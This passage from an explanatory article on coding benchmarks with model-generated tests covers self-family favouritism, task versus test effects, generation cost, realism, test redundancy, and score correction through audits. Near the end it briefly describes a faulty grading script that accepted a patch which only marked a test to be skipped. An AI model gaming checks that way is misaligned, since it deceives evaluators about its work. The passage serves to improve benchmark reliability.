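A model could also benefit from tests written by a model from the same developer. It might word messages or interpret unclear requirements the same way as the test writer, which would lower its false-rejection rate. It might also overlook the same cases, which would raise its false-acceptance rate. Both effects would raise its score without improving its programs.

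In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) looked for such an advantage using 1,800 code-completion tasks in six programming languages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about 600 tasks, including the surrounding code, the expected completion and the hidden assertions. Human reviewers then removed unsuitable tasks. Six of the nine models tested were newer models from the same three families.

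The researchers used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate how different factors affect the chance of a pass. The regression accounted for the model tested, the family that wrote the task, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the completion. Whether the tested model came from the same family as the task writer had a small effect that wasn't statistically significant. The nine models also ranked similarly on the three parts of the benchmark, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 between any two parts.

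Even with a correlation of 0.91, a few of the nine models could change rank. GPT-5.5 scored 43.5% overall and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.3%, so even a very small advantage on tests written by a model from the same family could decide which of the two ranks higher. A newer model may also have less in common with the older GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 than with a test-writing model of its own generation.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models write questions about computer science, mathematics, medicine and people's mental states, and ten models answer them. It compared each model's score on questions written by its own family with its score on questions written by other families. The differences were "typically modest in aggregate", but some families and subjects were exceptions.

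This comparison doesn't fully separate favouritism from difficulty. If one family writes easy questions, its own models will score higher on them than on other families' questions, but so will everyone else's. A fairer measure would subtract the gain that other families' models get from the same questions. BenchBench is also weak evidence about software tests, because its questions have answers that a program or a model can mark directly.

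Neither study separates the effect of the tests from the effect of the tasks. In DevBench, the same model wrote the task, the expected completion and the assertions, so an advantage from familiar tests could cancel out a disadvantage from the tasks. Measuring the effect of the tests alone requires changing the tests while keeping the tasks the same.

The published SWE-ABS results allow a rough check of this kind. GPT-5 wrote the new tests, and Yu and colleagues list how much each of the 29 models lost. The losses depend on the original scores, so it makes sense to compare similar models. Fifteen models originally scored between 58% and 75%:

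| | Seven OpenAI models | Eight models from other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average original score | 65.1% | 67.0% |
| Average loss | 16.3 points | 17.2 points |
| Loss as a share of the original score | 25.0% | 25.7% |

The two groups lost almost the same share of their original scores, so there is no sign that GPT-5's tests strongly favoured OpenAI's models. With so few models, a small advantage could easily go unnoticed. People had also corrected some of the tests, and the developers' tests remained in use, so a benchmark that relied entirely on unreviewed GPT-5 tests might favour OpenAI's models more.

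How high agents score can still depend on which model writes the tests. On a random sample of 50 tasks, tests written by GPT-5 lowered agents' scores by an average of 19.40 points, and tests written by GLM-4.7 lowered them by 15.93. Each model's tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 31 tasks. Scores from test suites written by different models are therefore not directly comparable, even if no model family has an advantage.

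### When the tasks change as well

Rahman and colleagues report a much larger difference between two benchmarks. They asked seven models to write Python classes, which bundle related data and functions. The models scored 84% to 89% on ClassEval, a benchmark of 100 classes, but only 25% to 34% on 400 classes from real open-source projects. One might conclude that artificial tests are easier to pass than real ones.

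The comparison between ClassEval and classes from real projects can't support that conclusion. The paper calls ClassEval "synthetic", but people wrote its tasks by hand, so this isn't a comparison between model-generated and human-written benchmarks. ClassEval's classes are also largely self-contained, whereas classes from real projects often rely on outside frameworks and project-specific conventions. For the real classes, a model received only an outline with the names of the class and its functions, their inputs and any descriptions the developers had written. The effect of the tests, whoever wrote them, therefore can't be separated from the effect of harder tasks and less complete instructions.

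Unfair tests could explain the whole difference in scores only if they rejected most correct solutions. Suppose a model really solved 86% of the tasks in both benchmarks, and the tests for the real classes accepted no wrong solutions. By the pass-rate formula, those tests would have to reject 65% of the model's correct solutions to lower its score to 30%, and more if they also accepted some wrong ones. A 65% rejection rate would be extreme, although GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected about half of the correct patches in SWEPatchTest.

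The models' errors don't settle the question either. On ClassEval, most failures came from false assertions. On the real classes, more came from code that used a missing attribute or a value of the wrong type. A model that misunderstands a project's conventions would make such errors, but a test could cause the same failure by using an attribute that the instructions never mentioned, as in the Pylint task.

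The models scored about the same on familiar and unfamiliar code. Half of the real classes came from an older collection that was probably in the models' training data, and the other half came from projects created after March 2025, which couldn't have been. Giving the models complete descriptions of the functions raised scores by at most 1 to 3 percentage points, so missing descriptions can't explain most of the gap. But even a complete description may leave out details that a test requires.

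Low scores on a benchmark don't show that its tests are strict. At the time of the SWE-ABS study, the best agent on SWE-bench Pro had solved only 45.89% of the tasks. Yet SWE-ABS's tests lowered scores by an average of 16.46 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, compared with 14.56 points on SWE-bench Verified. The Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the average loss is larger than it would be on the whole benchmark. Even so, the new tests rejected at least one patch that the original tests had accepted in 97 of the 150 tasks, so either the original tests missed many faults or the new ones were too strict.

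To separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the tests for ClassEval, researchers would have to grade each solution with test suites by different authors, both for the real classes and for ClassEval's own. The tasks would explain most of the gap if the real classes remained much harder with every suite, while the tests would explain most of it if the scores depended heavily on the suite.

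## What does scale gain, and what does it cost in realism?

Grading every solution with several test suites is practical only if tests take little effort to produce, as generated ones usually do. Generated tests also let benchmark builders use code that never had tests, and turn very recent work into tasks before models can train on it. But the tasks or tests may differ from real software work, and the benchmark may have errors that adding more tasks does not remove.

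### How much labour do generated tests save?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *NaturalCodeBench*, timed five programming experts as they prepared the same five problems twice. The experts first wrote reference solutions and tests by hand, which took 175.9 minutes on average, and then corrected GPT-4's drafts of both, which took 40.0 minutes. The two sets of tests covered about as much code. Line coverage was 93.7% for the handwritten tests and 90.3% for the corrected drafts, while branch coverage was 91.6% and 93.1%.

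The method itself probably saves less time than these figures suggest. The experts had already solved every problem by hand before the second round, so they knew what a correct answer looked like. The figures also include time spent on the reference solutions, so it's unclear how much of the saving came from the tests.

Systems newer than GPT-4 need much less human help. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had agents build four small benchmarks from written descriptions of the desired tasks. Finding and building each task took an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 in model fees, and 180 of the 198 finished tasks met all the researchers' criteria. But the bug-repair and issue-reproduction tasks use tests from the original projects, so this low price doesn't depend on generating tests.

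Three larger benchmarks support the same conclusion. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* reports that SessionFarmer, which generates its tests, needs about 106 minutes of machine time per task. People wrote the tasks for FrontierCode and spent over 40 hours on each. *SWE-Bench++*, which keeps the developers' tests, reports about 67 minutes of processing per task. The benchmarks measure time differently and contain different tasks, but the pattern makes sense. Generating tests takes far less time than having people write them for the benchmark, but it can't be quicker than using tests that developers have already written.

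Good generated tests also take much more computation to produce than quick ones. SessionFarmer used 69% of its tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) on checks and the revisions that followed. For 30 tasks whose tests needed revision, the whole process used 6.4 times as many tokens as a single unchecked attempt.

### Scaling up with developers' tests

SWE-Bench++ has 11,133 tasks from 3,971 projects in 11 programming languages, nearly five times as many as SWE-bench. Its pipeline began with 137,048 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files. The hardest step was getting old code to run again. A model filled in templates with software versions and installation commands, then used error messages to correct its mistakes.

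Only 20.8% of the pull requests ended up with a working environment and readable test results. The rate was 41% for Python but about 10% for C, C++ and C#. After further checks for unstable tests and unclear descriptions, 8.1% of the original pull requests remained.

A builder can therefore get thousands of tasks without generating any tests, if there are enough pull requests. But the filters skew the selection by excluding projects with fewer than about 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) or 10,000 lines of code, as well as any change that came without tests. The remaining tasks also inherit the weaknesses of the developers' tests, as SWE-Bench++ acknowledges.

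SWE-Bench++ can also supply fresh tasks. Each pull request has a date, so a builder can test a model only on changes made after the model's training data ends. The model may still have seen the same code if it appeared elsewhere earlier. Bouzenia and Pradel likewise took most of their issue-reproduction tasks from pull requests merged in 2026.

Generated tests help keep a benchmark fresh mainly when new code has no tests yet. They can't make an old task fresh, because a model that has memorised the published fix can still reproduce it. At most, they can remove an unfair advantage that memorisation gives. The Django test that required the parameter name `edit_only` favoured models that had memorised that name, and a new test that checks only the behaviour would not.

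### Real work that came without tests

In CropChat, the public benchmark that the SessionFarmer team built, 57.9% of the reference solutions change no test files. SWE-Bench++ would have discarded all of that work. CropChat has 242 tasks from 61 projects. SessionFarmer builds them from recorded conversations between developers and agents as follows:

1. A model groups the conversations and code changes that served one goal, and removes unrelated conversations.
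2. An agent writes the task description from what the developer requested or approved. In 87.6% of tasks, this includes something the developer said after the opening message.
3. The same agent makes up to five mutants of the reference solution, each of which breaks one requirement.
4. A second agent writes tests without seeing the mutants. The reference solution has to pass them three times, while the original code and every mutant have to fail.
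5. A third agent attempts the task from the description alone. The test-writing agent then judges whether this solution is correct, and revises the tests if they give a different verdict.

In one task, a server has a list of the internet addresses that may connect to it. An empty list should admit everyone, but a list containing only ranges of addresses should block anyone outside those ranges. One mutant admitted everyone even when the list contained only ranges. The first test suite missed this because its lists always mixed single addresses with ranges, so the agent added a test whose list contained only a range. Across all tasks, the first versions of the suites missed 20.7% of the mutants.

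The developers who did the original work are well placed to judge whether the tasks are realistic. Four engineers at a company reviewed 28 tasks that SessionFarmer had made from their own code, with two engineers assigned to each task, but they didn't review the tests. They accepted the grouping of the work in 94.6% of reviews. They accepted the task description in all 52 reviews that got that far, and called it an exact match in 84.6% of them.

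For the tests, the team had another model, GPT-6 Astra, judge whether patches were correct. It examined patches for 30 CropChat tasks whose tests had changed during refinement, and for 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. These are the results for patches by GPT-5.6 Terra (the last column follows from the team's other figures):

| Tests | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Score from the tests | Share of patches judged correct |
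|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropChat, first version | 8.1% | 68.0% | 21.8% | 57.5% |
| CropChat, refined | 24.3% | 34.0% | 48.3% | 57.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro, developer-written | 40.0% | 32.5% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE, commissioned | 19.7% | 27.8% | 26.0% | 12.0% |

Refinement halved the rate of false rejections and tripled the rate of false acceptances. The model's score on these tasks was 36 points too low before refinement and 9 points too low after. For patches by GPT-5.5, false rejections also fell, from 80.9% to 48.9%, and false acceptances rose from 12.5% to 30.0%.

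The team chose these 30 tasks because their first versions needed changes, so the sample is unfavourable. Even so, the refined tests were about as accurate as SWE-bench Pro's developer-written tests. The SWE-bench Pro score is almost exactly right, but only because its many false acceptances and false rejections cancel out.

The DeepSWE figures partly support Datacurve's claim that its tests seldom reject correct solutions. False rejections made up 3.3% of all attempts on DeepSWE and 17.3% on SWE-bench Pro. However, GPT-5.6 Terra produced only 18 correct patches for DeepSWE, and the tests rejected 5 of them, a share not much lower than on SWE-bench Pro. All these numbers depend on GPT-6 Astra's judgement, which may be wrong.

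### Realistic tasks and realistic tests

A realistic task is one that a programmer might really face. A realistic test requires what the project's users or maintainers would require. A benchmark can have either without the other:

| | Developer-written tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Real task** | SWE-bench, SWE-Bench++ | CropChat |
| **Artificial task** | BugPilot, SWE-Synth | AutoCodeBench |

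BugPilot and SWE-Synth create bugs in working projects and use the projects' existing tests to check repairs. Both systems mainly produce training data, but a benchmark could use the same methods.

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, had agents running Claude Sonnet 4 create bugs in two ways. Some agents had instructions to plant a subtle bug that would break an existing test. Others tried to add a feature to the project, and the team kept the result if it accidentally broke a test. The researchers concluded that planted bugs "lack diversity and are typically far simpler than real-world bugs". Their measurements support this only in part:

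| | Real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Planted bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average files changed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Average length of the patch, in tokens | 394 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's success rate | 70.8% | 54.6% | 41.4% |

Planted bugs were about the same size as real ones, and Claude repaired fewer of them. The planted bugs may still be simpler in some other sense.

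The evidence that planted bugs lack diversity is better. A model sorted the bugs into types, and most of the planted ones involved data that a program fails to update or data that two parts of a program share by mistake. However, the instructions for planting bugs had suggested several faults of these kinds, so different instructions might have produced a different mix. Accidental bugs had a more natural mix of types, but their patches were 11 times as long as those for real bugs.

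Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) tried to create natural-looking mistakes in *SWE-Synth* by deleting the body of a function or class and having a model rewrite it from the remaining code and documentation. If the new version failed at least one of the project's tests, they used it as a bug to repair. In one case, the model's version didn't handle invalid data, which is a common human mistake.

They then tested whether people could tell these bugs from real ones. Eleven participants with Python experience saw bugs with their fixes and error logs, and labelled each as real or synthetic. The participants were right in 55.17% of 377 answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 64.77% of the real bugs but 45.11% of the synthetic ones, mostly because they answered "real" 60% of the time. The overall result has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the participants did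 only slightly better than chance, if at all.

This shows that single bugs can look convincing, at least in a short code extract where a model wrote the descriptions for both kinds of bug. It doesn't show that the whole collection resembles real work. Each of a hundred leap-year mistakes in `parse_date` might look natural, but no real project has a hundred of them. The participants also saw only the bugs, so the result doesn't show whether generated tests look or behave like developers' tests.

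Artificial bugs may have another weakness as benchmark tasks. The correct code is the project's original version, which is often public, so a model may have trained on it even though the bug is new.

### When another test adds nothing

A model can also easily write hundreds of tests for one task, but many of them may expose the same faults. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* uses the rank of a matrix to measure how much separate information a set of tests contains. Each row is a wrong program and each column is a test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes.

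Suppose `parse_date` has four wrong versions. Version A lacks the century rule, B and C accept a thirteenth month, and D wrongly rejects 29 February 2000. Test 1 checks 29 February 1900, test 2 checks a thirteenth month, test 3 checks both, and test 4 checks 29 February 2000.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Version B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
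| Version C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Version D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so those two results determine the third. The rank here is 3, which is the largest number of columns such that none can be calculated from the others by adding and scaling.

Three well-chosen tests, such as 1, 2 and 4, are therefore enough to tell apart all the patterns of failure. They also catch every wrong program that the full set catches, because a program that passes all three has zeros in those columns, and any column calculated from zeros is zero too. The rank is only an upper limit on the number of tests needed to catch every wrong program. Here, tests 3 and 4 are enough to catch all four.

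The rank was below 20 for most of the contest problems in the study and close to 30 for some. A few dozen tests could therefore have replaced the full set for checking the wrong programs the researchers had collected.

The rank depends on which wrong programs are in the matrix. If nobody had submitted version A, tests 2 and 3 would have identical columns, and deleting test 3 would seem harmless. Removing both test 1 and test 3 would then leave the century rule unchecked. The method is good at showing that a large suite checks less than its test count suggests, but it can't show that a small suite will catch the next model's mistakes.

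A large number of tasks can also overstate how much information a benchmark contains. SWE-Synth produced 9,459 bugs from 35 versions of seven projects, or about 270 bugs per version. Bugs in the same code are likely to have similar difficulties. If the results of tasks from one version have a correlation of 0.05, a benchmark of all 9,459 bugs is only as precise as one with

9,459 / (1 + 269 × 0.05) ≈ 650

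independent tasks. The correlation of 0.05 is only an example, but it shows how quickly the advantage of a large collection can shrink.

### More tasks don't remove a bias

Even if all the tasks are independent, a larger benchmark reduces only one kind of error. A model's score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The standard error measures the typical size of this random variation. For a pass rate p on n tasks, it is

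√(p(1 − p) / n)

More tasks make a benchmark score more precise. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 0.5 points with 10,000.

Now suppose that commissioned tests grade the 100 tasks without bias, while generated tests grade the 10,000 tasks and raise the score by 6 points on average. The typical total error combines the bias and the standard error:

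√(bias² + standard error²)

This gives 5 points for the small benchmark and √(6² + 0.5²), or about 6.02 points, for the large one. The small benchmark is slightly more accurate, and even 70 unbiased tasks would be about as accurate as the 10,000.

The larger benchmark is also misleadingly precise. A model that really solves half of all such tasks will score near 56% on it, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 57%, which excludes the true value of 50%. The small benchmark's interval is about 20 points wide, which at least makes the uncertainty obvious.

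For ranking models, the large benchmark may still be better, as long as its tests raise every model's score by about the same amount. Suppose two models really solve 50% and 53% of tasks. With separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, far too large to detect a gap of 3. With sets of 10,000, it would be 0.7. (Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces both figures.)

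### Correcting the score with an audited sample

Careful reviewers can check a random sample of the generated tests' verdicts, and a builder can use the errors they find to correct the score on the full benchmark. This means the builder doesn't have to choose between the two benchmarks.

Suppose a model scores 52% on 10,000 tasks with generated tests. Reviewers then examine its solutions to 400 of those tasks, chosen at random. They find that the tests wrongly passed 32 solutions (8% of the 400) and wrongly failed 16 (4%). The corrected score is

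52% − 8% + 4% = 48%

To find the standard error, give each audited task a correction of −1 if the tests wrongly passed the solution, +1 if they wrongly failed it, and 0 if they were right. The average correction is −0.04. Its variance is the average of the squared corrections minus the square of the average:

0.08 + 0.04 − (−0.04)² = 0.1184

The correction therefore has a standard error of √(0.1184 / 400), or 1.7 points. The original score adds 0.5 points of uncertainty, for a combined standard error of √(1.7² + 0.5²), or about 1.8 points.

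With only the 400 audited tasks, the standard error would be √(0.48 × 0.52 / 400), or 2.5 points. The 10,000 generated verdicts reduce it, even though 12% of them are wrong. Without them, reviewers would have to audit about 780 tasks to get the same precision.

This works only if the generated tests are fairly accurate. On the 30 CropChat tasks, the refined tests wrongly passed 10.3% of GPT-5.6 Terra's patches and wrongly failed 19.5%. At those error rates, a corrected score based on 400 audited tasks would have a standard error of 2.7 points, slightly worse than the 2.5 points from using the audited tasks alone.

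The sample also has to be random. If reviewers examine only suspicious tasks, as OpenAI did in its first audit of SWE-bench Verified, they will overestimate the errors in the benchmark as a whole. The tests' errors can also differ between models, so the correction for one model may be wrong for another, and reviewers would ideally audit a sample of each model's solutions. This would take a lot of human work, though much less than writing 10,000 test suites by hand.

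### Checks before publishing a benchmark

An audit can correct a score, but it's better to fix bad tests before anyone uses them. Five checks cover the main problems. The examples show what each check would find in tests for `parse_date`:

| Check | A problem it would find | A problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution passes | A wrong expected result for 29 February 2000 | A required error message that only the reference solution uses |
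| A dummy program fails | A test that accepts any output | A missing century rule |
| Mutants fail | No test for a century year | A fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Varied correct solutions pass | A required error message that only the reference solution uses | An unstated requirement that all these solutions happen to meet |
| Every assertion follows from the description | A required result for one-digit months, which the description doesn't mention | An assertion that the reviewer wrongly thinks the description supports |

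The reference solution should pass several times, each in a fresh environment. In BenchMeUp, 108 of the 198 tasks failed at least one such run before agents repaired them, often because the setup depended on files left over from earlier work. A failure can also mean that the reference solution is wrong. SessionFarmer dropped 18 tasks because the reference solution conflicted with the task description.

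ProgramBench used dummy programs to remove weak tests. Such programs should include attempts to cheat. BenchMeUp's agents checked that their scripts accepted the known fix and rejected an empty patch, but Bouzenia and Pradel still found faulty checking scripts in 6 of the 40 tasks they inspected. One script accepted a patch that only marked a test to be skipped, because no test then failed.

Mutants are most useful if the test writer can't see them. Otherwise the writer could add a test for one altered line and leave the rest of the requirement unchecked. When a mutant passed SessionFarmer's tests, the test-writing agent learned which requirement the mutant broke, when the fault appeared and what resulted, but never saw the mutant's code.

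Varied correct solutions are the hardest to obtain. For contest problems, *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* used eight correct programs per problem, because a single program may return some output even for an invalid input. The programs had to be fast, because slow ones can time out on valid but demanding tests and make those tests look wrong. SessionFarmer used only one independent attempt per task, and running and reviewing these attempts and making the resulting revisions took 42% of its tokens. One attempt is probably too few, since the refined tests still rejected at least a third of the correct patches on the 30 tasks. Several solutions from different models would be a stronger check, and solutions written by people would be stronger still.

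The last check needs a reviewer who hasn't seen the reference solution and so can't mistake its incidental choices for requirements. For each assertion, the reviewer looks for the sentence in the description that justifies it. If there isn't one, the builder can delete the assertion or add the missing requirement to the description. For one-digit months, adding "Months must have two digits" would be enough.
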